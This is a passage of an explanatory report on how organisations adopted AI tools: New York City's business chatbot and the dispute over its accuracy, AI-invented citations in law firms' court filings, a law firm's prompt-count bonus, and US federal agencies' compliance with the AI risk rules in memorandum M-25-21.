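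In 2024 the chatbot gave confident wrong answers, but the auditors mostly describe refusals and inconsistencies. They retested questions from the press reports, and their findings include no new example of illegal advice. The agency may have made the chatbot safer partly by making it answer less often. A business owner who gets a wrong answer may break the law, which is worse than losing a minute to a refusal.

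### The dispute over accuracy

The agency told the auditors that the chatbot was more than 95 percent accurate week after week. The auditors recalculated the rate for August 2025 and got between 84.8 and 92.7 percent. The agency and the auditors also drew very different conclusions about users from the same 50 negative ratings.

| Figure | Source | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 95% accurate | Agency | Accurate answers ÷ questions "recorded" |
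| 84.8% to 92.7% accurate | Auditors | Accurate answers ÷ questions asked |
| About 2.25% negative feedback | Agency | 50 negative ratings ÷ about 2,200 questions |
| 71.4% negative feedback | Auditors | 50 negative ratings ÷ 70 ratings |

The two accuracy figures differ because the agency counted fewer questions. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, the agency records 900 of them, and 860 of those get an accurate answer. The agency's method gives 860 ÷ 900, or 95.6 percent, and the auditors' method gives 860 ÷ 1,000, or 86 percent. The auditors' lowest figure was 84.8 percent. If the agency's rate was at least 95 percent, its count left out at least 10.7 percent of the questions asked (1 − 84.8 ÷ 95).

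The better method depends on what happened to the missing questions, which the audit does not explain. If the chatbot failed to answer them, the auditors' figure is closer to what users experienced. If they were spam or test messages, the agency was right to leave them out. The agency also left out answers it had classed as having "room for improvement", which would make its rate look better if some of them were partly wrong.

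Neither figure is an independent measure of accuracy, since the auditors changed the denominator but kept the agency's judgments about which answers were accurate. The auditors had reason to doubt those judgments, because the August report listed no inconsistent answers although they had found several in their own tests. But a review of real conversations will reveal inconsistency only if two people happen to ask the same question. The auditors' tests were not a random sample, and the auditors acknowledge that the results can't be projected to all answers.

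A single accuracy percentage also counts an error about the mayor's name the same as one about firing a pregnant worker, though a few serious errors could matter more than all the rest. Users asked the chatbot roughly 2,200 questions in July and August 2025. About 110 answers would have been inaccurate at 95 percent accuracy, and about 330 at 84.8 percent.

The agency could have afforded a better measurement. It could have drawn 300 questions at random, including those that got no answer, and asked someone who knew city law but hadn't worked on the project to grade the responses. If 5 percent were wrong, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points either way. Asking each question several times would also have measured consistency.

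### Who leaves a rating

The 70 ratings cover only about 3 percent of the questions. The auditors' 71.4 percent is accurate for the users who left ratings, but those users may not be typical. A user who gets a useless answer has more reason to press "thumbs down" than a satisfied user has to press "thumbs up".

The agency's figure of 2.25 percent has a bigger problem, because it counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied. Some of those users may have given up without rating the answer, and some may have believed a wrong answer. Based on the ratings alone, the share of questions with a dissatisfied user could be anywhere from 2 percent (only the 50 negative ratings) to 99 percent (everything except the 20 positive ones).

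To narrow this range, it's necessary to assume how much likelier dissatisfied users were to leave a rating. If d is the share who were dissatisfied and r is how many times likelier they were to rate, then

50 / 20 = r × d / (1 − d)

If satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate the chatbot, 71 percent of users were dissatisfied. If dissatisfied users were ten times as likely to rate it, the share falls to 20 percent. The agency's figure of 2.25 percent would require them to have been more than 100 times as likely. The true share is probably well below the auditors' figure and well above the agency's.

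Even a perfect satisfaction survey would not measure accuracy. An employer might rate the false answer that keeping workers' tips is legal more highly than the correct answer that it is illegal.

### The agency's reply and the missing test records

The agency disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations. Most concerned the wider MyCity program, but the last was to conduct "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The agency replied that it already did this and that it reviewed the chatbot's responses every week. It also said the auditors relied on "isolated examples without proportional context".

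That complaint is reasonable about the trash and summer-camp questions, since a few examples can't show how often a chatbot fails. But they do show that the problem existed, and the agency did not deny it. Weekly reviews are useful, but they cover only questions that people have already asked and had answered, whereas red-teaming can find a dangerous answer before any user sees it.

The agency gave the auditors a one-page summary of a test from 2023 as evidence of its testing. The auditors could not tell from it whether the testers had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers, or how often they had tested. The agency may have tested more than it documented. But if it tested the chatbot on basic business rules before the launch, either the test missed errors that reporters later found easily, or officials knew of the errors and launched anyway.

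The auditors and the agency also disagreed about speed. In the agency's own tests, the chat window took more than 24 seconds to open. The auditors applied the city's three-second standard for simple pages. As it had with accuracy, the agency chose a measure its chatbot passed, classing this as a complex transaction, for which the standard allows an average of 30 seconds.

### Why the chatbot stayed online

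The city could easily have withdrawn the chatbot at any time. Unlike a company that has dismissed its call-center staff, it had kept its earlier services running, so business owners could still have used 311 and the web pages the chatbot drew on.

Withdrawing the chatbot would have been politically difficult. Adams had presented it as proof that his administration was not afraid of technology, and at the April press conference he said that "only those who are fearful" would run away from a tool because it had problems. After that, withdrawing it would have made him look fearful. No document shows that this was why the chatbot stayed online, but his public statements make it a plausible reason.

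The harm was also hard to see. The Markup could not tell whether anyone had acted on the false information, and no public record names a business that broke the law because of it. The 2022 law required the city to report the number of complaints about the portal and the average response time each year from 2025, but not what the complaints were about. The chatbot also received only about 35 questions a day in the summer of 2025, too few to attract constant attention. Low use limited the harm, but it also weakened the case for keeping the chatbot.

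Reporters and auditors learned a lot about the chatbot but could not force a decision. The reporters could only ask it questions, as any user could. The auditors could also examine internal reports, which is how they discovered that the accuracy rate left out some questions. But their report came 21 months after the first article, and the agency was free to reject its recommendations.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office on January 1, 2026, decided to shut down the chatbot. On January 28, he called it "functionally unusable" at a press conference about the city's budget, according to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot*. The Markup confirmed that it was offline by February 4, when the chatbot's page displayed a notice that the "beta test has ended".

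Mamdani put the cost of the chatbot at about half a million dollars, or 0.004 percent of the $12 billion budget gap he was trying to close, and acknowledged that saving this amount would not close the gap. The actual saving may have been smaller, because the city could not recover the nearly $600,000 reportedly spent on building the chatbot's foundations, and it was unclear how much the chatbot cost to run.

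Mamdani's spokesperson said that a member of his transition team had seen the reporting by The Markup and THE CITY and had presented the chatbot to him as a possible budget cut. She did not mention the audit when she explained the decision. Adams had responded to the same reporting by ordering repairs, but Mamdani had not launched the chatbot and had no reason to defend it.

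## Fabricated citations in law firms' court filings

Many lawyers have filed documents citing decisions that they got from a chatbot and that no court ever issued. Court rules require lawyers to check the law they cite, and looking up a decision takes minutes. Business owners who got wrong answers from New York City's chatbot, by contrast, often had no quick way to discover the error.

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an airline passenger's injury claim in a federal court in New York, made the problem famous. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing several decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had checked whether a case was real only by asking ChatGPT, and he accepted its answer that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and wrote that a "fake opinion is not 'existing law'". More than two years later, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama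 quoted that line in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Sanctions Against Cassie D. Preston* (2025), about a lawyer at Gordon Rees.

### How a language model invents a case

In April 2025, lawyers for Jacquelyn Lacey, who was suing the insurer State Farm, cited this decision in a brief:

*Booth v. Allstate Ins. Co.*, 198 Cal.App.3d 1357, 1366 (1989)

The citation gives the two parties, the volume of a series of California appeal decisions, the decision's first page, the page of the quoted passage, and the year. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge who was handling a dispute over evidence in the case, searched for the decision by number and by name and found nothing. He recounts this in a 2025 order filed with the federal trial court for central California (C.D. Cal.).

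A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, given the text so far. Legal citations follow a rigid format, and a model's training data includes many of them. In a passage about insurers acting in bad faith, the likely continuation is a citation with a large insurer as a party, the California reports as the source, and a four-digit page number. Each part can be plausible even if the citation as a whole matches no real case, and a model that relies only on its training does not look the case up.

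A lawyer's request can make fabrication more likely. As the Alabama court points out, a lawyer who starts from a mistaken view of the law may steer the model toward text that supports the mistake. When a lawyer asks for decisions supporting a theory that no court has accepted, an invented decision fits the request better than any real one.

Many legal research tools reduce the risk by searching a database of real decisions and giving the model the text. They can still misquote a decision or cite it for something it does not support. Lacey's brief also cited *National Steel Products*, a real case, but attributed a long quotation to it that does not appear in the decision. An error like this is harder to catch because a search for the case finds a real decision.

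### The checks that should come before filing

A lawyer can catch these errors with a few ordinary steps:

1. Search for the citation in a legal database. This exposes cases that don't exist.
2. Open the decision and find the quoted words on the cited page.
3. Read enough to confirm that the decision supports the argument and that no later court has overturned it.
4. Have a second person repeat the check on the final version.

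A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer assures the court by filing that, after reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments have a basis in law. Bankruptcy courts have an equivalent rule.

Spot checks are a poor substitute for checking everything. About nine of the 27 citations in Lacey's brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. A reviewer who looked up five citations at random would have had an 89 percent chance of picking at least one of the nine. If the reviewer only confirmed that the five cases existed, the chance of finding a problem would have fallen to 34 percent, because only the two invented cases would have failed that check. Even a spot check that found an error would have left most of the errors in place unless it led the reviewer to check the rest.

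### What the database of cases counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It listed 912 cases in late January 2026 and more than 1,300 by April, according to Lat's *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?* The database grew by more than four cases a day, though some additions may have been older decisions that Charlotin had only just found. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiled him in November, and the total is probably much higher by now. In Britain, a separate tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

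Charlotin's database includes a case when a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that someone relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough. Most of the material is false citations, but the database also covers invented quotations, misdescribed decisions and made-up exhibits. It leaves out errors lawyers caught before filing and will miss many that the parties corrected without a ruling. It can't show how common the problem is, since nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI.

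More than half of the cases involve people representing themselves. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (October 2025) found 160 such cases in the database's US entries, compared with 114 involving lawyers or their staff. The 50 newest entries worldwide in late January 2026 were similar, with 28 self-represented people, 21 lawyers and one prosecutor. If the proportions were the same in April, about 550 of the 1,300 cases involved lawyers.

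People who represent themselves often can't afford a lawyer and have no colleague to check their work. Law firms have colleagues, paid databases and, increasingly, written rules on AI, so their failures are more useful for learning which internal controls work.

### Three filings from firms with AI rules

Sullivan & Cromwell, Gordon Rees and K&L Gates all had rules on AI when they were involved in filings with false citations. K&L Gates's case was Lacey's suit against State Farm, which it worked on with a smaller firm, Ellis George.

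| | Sullivan & Cromwell | Gordon Rees | K&L Gates and Ellis George |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Emergency motion, April 2026 | Motion to reconsider, July 2025 | Ten-page brief, April 2025 |
| AI rule in force | Training before access; lawyers must check all output | Approved tools only; users must verify output before it leaves the firm | K&L Gates blocked AI tools for untrained lawyers; no Ellis George rule on record |
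| Step skipped | Check of the AI output, by a lawyer the firm did not name | The signing lawyer's usual database check | Check of the citations in an outline passed between the firms |
| Second review | Yes, but it missed the errors | None on record | None; each side assumed the other had checked |
| Who found the errors | Another law firm in the case | The judge and the opposing parties | The special master |
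| Change afterward | New review of all filings in the case; wider changes under consideration | Mandatory citation checks, more training, reviews of the lawyer's other work | None on record |

Sullivan & Cromwell had the most detailed rules. Its lawyers had to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and the firm tracked completion. The firm told them in training to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check every citation independently. The firm also advises OpenAI on the "safe and ethical deployment" of AI (Above the Law, *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter*, 2026).

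On April 9, 2026, the firm filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case concerning Prince Global Holdings. A week later, lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner alerted the firm to errors in the motion. Two days after that, Andrew Dietderich, the partner in charge, wrote to the judge to apologize and list the corrections. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reproduces the substance of his letter. He took responsibility and did not say which lawyer had broken the policy. PYMNTS notes that he also did not name the AI tool.

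Dietderich wrote in the letter that the firm's second review, a separate process for checking citations, had missed the AI errors and also other errors that seemed to come from people. The roughly 40 corrections across several documents included wrong volume numbers, quotations that were not in the cited cases, and simple formatting mistakes. A careful reader checking the citations against the decisions should have caught many of these. The AI errors therefore revealed that the review was already unreliable, at least for this motion. Emergency motions leave little time for review, which may partly explain the failure, but Dietderich did not offer that as an excuse.

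Cassie Preston of Gordon Rees represented a medical-services company in the bankruptcy of an Alabama hospital that owed it money. She had little experience of bankruptcy law and told the court that she lacked the time to make up for it, but she did not consult the firm's bankruptcy group. In July 2025 the judge twice told her that the authorities she had cited did not support her theory. She then filed a motion asking him to reconsider, without doing her usual check in the legal database Westlaw. The judge, who had become skeptical, checked the motion's citations, as did the hospital and one of its lenders. All three found false citations.

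At a hearing in August, Preston told the judge no one had used generative AI to prepare the motion. She later admitted that this was untrue and that she had known someone else had used it. Gordon Rees had no record that she had acknowledged its June 2023 AI policy. She had read the firm's handbook when she joined but did not remember everything in it.

The firm then did more in response than any of the others on record. It paid all $55,721.20 of its opponents' legal fees. It collected about 2,700 documents Preston had prepared, and a partner who checked the citations in her court filings found an AI-invented one in a Georgia case. It assigned a partner to each case she had been handling alone. In September 2025 it adopted a policy requiring lawyers to check every filing in full or confirm that another lawyer on the case had done so. The court publicly reprimanded Preston and revoked her permission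 to appear in the case. The only further penalty it imposed on the firm was a requirement to certify that its staff had read and acknowledged the policies.

### How two firms each relied on the other

The sworn statements in the Lacey case show in more detail how a check can be missed. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for a trial and had no time to draft the brief. He used three AI tools, two of them made for lawyers, to create an outline with case citations. On April 9 he emailed it to Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, and Keian Vahedy, an associate there, without mentioning that he had used AI.

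Three lawyers handled the brief over five days, and each had a reason to think that checking the citations was someone else's job. Vahedy, who wrote the draft, checked the cases he had found himself on Westlaw but not those from the outline, because he believed Copeland had already checked them. He had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. Keech read the draft for its broad argument and presumed that someone would check the citations before filing. Copeland, whose firm was to finalize and file the brief, assumed that someone had already checked them.

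K&L Gates's control on AI worked as designed, since neither of its lawyers on the brief had access to AI tools. But it covered only the tools the firm's own lawyers could use, not text that came from outside. A rule requiring a check of every citation, whatever its source, would have covered the outline. Gordon Rees adopted such a rule after its own case. This kind of rule also applies when the drafter fails to disclose the use of AI, as Copeland did, or denies it, as Preston did.

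Wilner found the errors partly because the brief was persuasive. The authorities it cited intrigued him, so he looked them up to learn more. He might have missed a less interesting false citation. He wrote that he had come close to including the false material in a judicial order.

He struck the brief, refused Lacey the documents she sought, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them. He accepted the individual lawyers' apologies and did not penalize them. Lacey paid none of the money, but she lost the motion through no fault of her own.

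### Corrections that stopped too soon

Lawyers can undo a faulty filing by withdrawing it, but several handled the withdrawal worse than the original error. Just after 4 p.m. on the day he received Lacey's brief, Wilner emailed her lawyers that he could not find two of the citations. About two hours later they filed a new version that replaced those two but still contained around half a dozen AI errors. Vahedy wrote in the covering email that the two had been "inadvertently included". He did not mention AI, which he did not yet know about.

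Two false citations in one brief should have made the lawyers doubt all 27. Checking them at five minutes each would have taken one person two and a quarter hours, or two people a little over one. Wilner suggested that resubmitting the brief was perhaps the lawyers' worst failure, because by then they had been warned. Keech said he had thought the problem was probably limited to what the special master had already identified.

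Other lawyers have made similar partial corrections. Less than 90 minutes before the hearing, Preston responded to her opponents' list of errors with two more filings, which attributed one of the invented quotations to a different case. In a Florida case that the Alabama court describes, a lawyer filed more than fifteen documents with invented material over about three months, including his response when the court ordered him to explain why it should not punish him for invented citations. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes another lawyer who, after learning that his quotations did not exist, removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court fined him $2,500 and did not punish the firm.

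Lawyers are tempted to make a narrow correction, which treats the error as an accident, because a full one requires them to admit that nobody checked the document. Sullivan & Cromwell instead reviewed everything it had filed in the case, reported the minor errors it found in other documents, and arranged to file a corrected motion on the day of the letter. Butler Snow went further, with a review few small firms could afford, after one of its partners used ChatGPT in breach of firm policy. According to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers off a case*, it hired another firm to review citations in its lawyers' other federal cases, and 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 legal references.

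### Automation bias and the limits of a second review

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than usual. Fluent text encourages it, since people often judge a writer's care by the quality of the prose, and a language model writes polished sentences whether or not the facts in them are right. Long stretches of correct output also encourage it, because someone who has checked 50 citations and found no errors has less reason to expect one in the next.

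Above the Law argues that the danger grows as AI does more of the drafting, because people join later, when the document already looks finished, and edit it with "a slightly lighter red pen". This is one legal journalist's opinion, but it fits the second review at Sullivan & Cromwell.

Automation bias explains only some of these failures. Copeland may be an example, since he believed that his AI-assisted notes reflected current law, even though he knew of the state bar's guidance on the risks. The K&L Gates lawyers did not know that AI had been used. They trusted a respected senior colleague, as lawyers did long before AI. Preston mostly lacked time and expertise. Warning people about AI might help with automation bias, but it would do little about trust in colleagues or a lack of time and expertise.

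He and colleagues found that human reviewers at the software company with the doubling goal increasingly approved code changes without comment. Automation bias could also explain this, but so could better code or a longer queue. A law firm could run a more direct test by inserting a few false citations into internal drafts, recording how many its reviewers caught, and removing the rest before filing. If it gave some reviewers an AI-written draft and others a human-written one with the same false citations, the difference in how many they caught would measure the bias. The firm would also learn whether a second review was working before a judge or an opponent found a false citation in a filing.

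The value of a second review depends on whether the reviewers work independently. If the first reviewer misses one false citation in five, and the second misses one in five of those that remain, only 4 percent get through. But if the second reviewer assumes that the first has checked the citations, and so misses four in five of those that remain, 16 percent get through. A single review would let through 20 percent, so the firm has paid for a second review that adds little protection.

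Seniority can make independent checking harder. Copeland called himself the most senior lawyer on the team, and the associate drafting the brief would have had to question his research. The Butler Snow partner who used ChatGPT was an assistant leader of his practice group. Lat assumed that an associate was to blame at Sullivan & Cromwell, which may be right, but partners make the same mistake. A junior lawyer may hesitate to ask a partner whether the cases are real. A firm can make the check routine so that no one has to express distrust.

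Reviewers also need time to read carefully, because the value of their approval depends on it, as with Amazon's peer review of changes to live systems. In a Delaware case, a local lawyer said he had received a brief with AI-invented authorities at the last minute but took responsibility for it anyway. The judge found that he and two other lawyers had all broken professional rules but penalized only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

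### Weak evidence of a link to adoption mandates

No public record shows that leaders at Sullivan & Cromwell, Gordon Rees, K&L Gates or Ellis George set a target for AI use. The first three had rules that restricted it. These cases therefore fall into the weakest of the three grades of evidence on pressure to adopt AI, although there is good evidence of other pressures. Lacey's lawyers told Wilner they had been looking for ways to save time while resources were short, and Copeland described their haste to meet the filing deadline.

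Keech said in his sworn statement that clients increasingly demand that lawyers become familiar with legal AI tools. This could pressure a firm to use AI much as an adoption mandate does, particularly if clients also expect lower bills, which would leave less paid time for checking. But Keech was describing the profession in general, and nothing suggests that Lacey asked her lawyers to use AI.

Pfefferkorn identified the firms behind the 114 US cases involving lawyers, decided from June 2023 to early October 2025. She counted 129 firms because some cases involved more than one.

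| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101 to 1,000 lawyers | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government offices | 2 | 1.6% |

Roughly half of the firms in this sample were lawyers working alone, with no chief executive to issue a mandate like Meta's or Accenture's. Few of the firms with a handful of lawyers are likely to have had usage dashboards. Formal mandates therefore can't be the main cause of these cases. Pfefferkorn instead points to heavy workloads and a lack of support, which make a tool that might save time attractive to the lawyers least able to check its output.

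Most law firms are small, so small firms would make up most of the cases in the table even if every firm had the same error rate. The table therefore does not show that lawyers at small firms are more careless. To compare the rates, a researcher would need to know how many documents each group files and how many of them involve AI. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing or settle them privately with an opponent, which would keep those errors out of the database. The sample ends before the rulings on Gordon Rees and the errors at Sullivan & Cromwell.

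Some of the lawyers used AI tools built for legal work. Of the 34 cases that identified a tool, 18 involved some version of ChatGPT, six involved Westlaw's AI tools, and three involved those of its competitor LexisNexis. Pfefferkorn also cites research by Stanford colleagues who found frequent errors in several legal research products. They tested the products alongside GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced, so the error rates probably don't apply to current tools. But a firm that buys a legal product still needs to check its output, as Copeland's outline showed.

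### Shoosmiths' million prompts

The British law firm Shoosmiths offered its staff a collective bonus of £1 million if they submitted one million prompts to Microsoft's Copilot, but barred them from using it for legal work. Staff reached the target early, and the firm then moved from counting prompts to measuring how skillfully people used AI.

Shoosmiths' ban on using Copilot for legal work limits the harm a bad prompt can do. Employees can add to the prompt total by asking Copilot to shorten an email or plan a meeting, where a mistake will rarely harm a client. The same target applied to legal research would have rewarded each extra question about case law, but not the time spent checking the answers. The firm gave up whatever Copilot could have contributed to legal work, but its staff could practice on lower-risk tasks.

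K&L Gates restricted who could use AI tools, while Shoosmiths restricted what its staff could use Copilot for. Both limits depend on behavior the firm can't fully control. K&L Gates could not stop another firm from sending it AI-generated research, and a ban on using Copilot for legal work relies on lawyers to obey it when a deadline is close and the tool is open on their screens. Sullivan & Cromwell's experience suggests they may not, so Shoosmiths would still need to check every citation in its filings.

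Reaching a million prompts early is also hard to interpret. The staff may have found Copilot more useful than expected, or the target may have been too low. Some of the prompts may also have been padding, though that is less likely with a shared bonus than with the medical-device company's individual quota. Any of these could produce the same total, which is a good reason to stop counting once people have started using the tool.

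Measuring skill could reward the checking that a prompt count leaves out, if the firm counts checking as a skill. An employee can write excellent prompts and still accept a false answer. Testing whether staff can find an invented case in a page of real ones would come closer to what a court expects of them.

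## US federal agencies told to adopt AI quickly

On April 3, 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget ordered federal agencies to speed up their use of AI. The order, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), also gave them a year to test and monitor their riskiest systems or stop using them. It replaced a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration that had required many of the same checks.

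By the end of the year, some agencies had completed the work, others had moved systems out of the riskiest category, and several had published no update.

### What M-25-21 requires

Under the memorandum, agencies must remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that slow the adoption of AI. Each agency must appoint a chief AI officer to promote its use, and the larger ones must publish a strategy for expanding it. The memorandum puts pressure on agencies to adopt AI, but the budget office did not set a government-wide target for the number of systems or users. Individual agencies could set their own targets, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did a month later.

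The checks apply only to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights, safety or access to services. The budget office presumes this when AI plays that role in certain fields, including diagnosing patients, deciding who receives federal benefits and identifying criminal suspects. For every high-impact use, an agency must:

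1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects real-world conditions. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code can send the system questions and examine its answers.
2. Write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the system for faults and unexpected effects.
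4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Offer people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

If a high-impact use does not meet these minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using the AI. The memorandum therefore combines pressure to adopt AI with duties to validate it, escalate problems and roll it back, none of which came with the medical-device company's quota.

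A weakness of this design is that the chief AI officer has to both promote AI and oversee compliance with the checks on it. The independent reviewer also works for the same agency, whose leaders may want the system in use.

### The case for moving quickly

Federal agencies are slow to buy technology. Eric Ueland, the budget office's deputy director for management, said that purchasing and security reviews often take so long that agencies can get only outdated tools, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. AI makes the problem worse because a pilot project can become obsolete before an agency expands it, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Brookings interviewed current and former technologists from eight agencies and found a risk-averse culture in which even talented people may choose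 the conventional option unless their leaders clearly support experiments. White House directives under both Biden and Trump gave some of them the backing they needed to experiment.

Delay also harms people in ways that are easy to overlook. If the FDA takes an extra six months to approve a good drug, some patients who would have benefited from it suffer, but few will know that a faster review could have helped them. A patient harmed by an AI error is much easier to identify, so officials who fear blame may spend too long on testing. An order from above can correct for this.

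A simple comparison shows when a test is worth the wait. Testing does more good than harm when

p × H > B × T

where p is the chance that the test catches a serious fault, H is the harm the fault would have caused, B is the system's benefit per month, and T is the number of months the test takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system saves an agency $500,000 a month and a test would take two months. The delay costs $1 million. If the test has a 5 percent chance of catching a fault that would cost $4 million, it is worth only $200,000, and the agency should launch without it. If the fault would wrongly cut off benefits and do $100 million of harm, the same test is worth $5 million.

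This supports the budget office's approach of requiring full testing only where mistakes would be serious. But the approach depends on each agency correctly classifying its own systems.

### Waivers and easier ways around the tests

An agency has several lawful ways to run AI without meeting all seven practices. A waiver is the most obvious, but the memorandum makes waivers harder to obtain than the alternatives.

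| Route | Who decides | Conditions | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | Written finding that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations; yearly recertification; report to the budget office within 30 days; public summary | One identified by FedScoop |
| Finding that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact | An "appropriate agency official" | Written notice to the chief AI officer; public summary | 110 uses |
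| Pilot | The chief AI officer | Limited scale and duration; a choice to take part, when possible; minimum practices where practicable | No separate count |

The waiver was for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and it covered only the independent review. The Department of Energy had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it apparently did not need a waiver. The National Archives lets its chief AI officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Strict limits on waivers achieve little if an official can avoid the same tests by classifying a system as not high-impact.

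Many of those decisions depend on the phrase "principal basis". Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the inventories for Brookings, told FedScoop that the definition is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and that asking whether it plays any part would be much easier. If a caseworker approves nearly every recommendation without reading the file, as some lawyers did with citations, the AI is in effect making the decision, even though the agency can argue that it only advises. The budget office anticipated part of this problem, since its memorandum allows a use to be high-impact even when a person oversees it.

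The inventories do not suggest wholesale evasion. Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those in the Biden administration's higher-risk categories, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. Another eight uses gained the label. Some of the downgrades may have been correct, because the new definition is narrower.

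### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 as high-impact. Growth since 2024 is hard to measure. Brookings put it at 69 percent, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put it at 105 percent, starting from a lower 2024 total. Some of the increase came from fuller reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects.

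Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in service lacked some of the required information about risk controls. When an agency left a field blank, nobody outside the agency could confirm that it had run the test, though it may have done so and not filled in the form.

The deadline was April 3, 2026, and the memorandum did not provide for extensions. FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and compared their answers with the agencies' published inventories.

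| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short; listed one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been in a pilot; listed no appeal process for the other two |
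| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed its independent review as incomplete |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabeled both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | No updated inventory |

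The best evidence that the deadline had some effect is that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) withdrew four high-impact uses from service around the date by which they had to comply or stop. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* lists 215 high-impact uses at the VA, the most of any agency, including those not yet in service. But the Environmental Protection Agency still listed a deployed system that did not meet the requirements, and the memorandum sets no penalty for keeping such a system in use.

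Five departments had published nothing new, and two of them use AI in law enforcement. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search a database for a match. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse for missing a deadline it had known about. Agencies had had more than a year to prepare, because the Biden administration introduced similar practices in March 2024.

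Some agencies were behind on even simpler duties. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Small Business Administration (SBA) should have published AI inventories from 2021 onward but released its first in March 2026. The SBA said its seven AI projects were all at an early stage, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

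### Chatbots in veterans' medical care

VA's compliance covered only the systems it had labeled high-impact. It had not given that label to VA GPT or Microsoft's Copilot Chat, two general chatbots into which its clinical staff can enter patient information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found 135 prompts that employees had shared with colleagues. Of these, 79 were clinical, and most of those were for drafting medical record notes.

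VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts a note. VA classed the scribe as high-impact, so it had to test the tool before deployment and monitor it afterward. Clinicians could also draft the same kind of note with a tool that VA did not have to test.

VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and said users were responsible for the results. The inspectors called the comparison flawed, because a search engine links to existing pages while a chatbot writes new text that can go into a patient's record. They cited a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5 percent of the output was invented, and 44 percent of the invented material could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The chatbots' error rate at VA could be higher or lower, since VA did not test the prompts its staff were using.

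VA could have tested the most common clinical prompts and told staff to use those, even though no agency can test every possible use of a general chatbot. The inspectors used Copilot Chat in their own review, with prompts that colleagues had evaluated, and checked its output against the source documents.

The review is unusually good evidence of how a mandate can weaken validation, because officials gave the mandate as their reason. One AI leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to minimize bureaucratic oversight and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspectors agreed that this was consistent with part of M-25-21, but noted that the memorandum also requires safeguards proportionate to the risk. VA leaders had also told Congress of a policy to "aggressively deploy" AI, according to U.S. Medicine.

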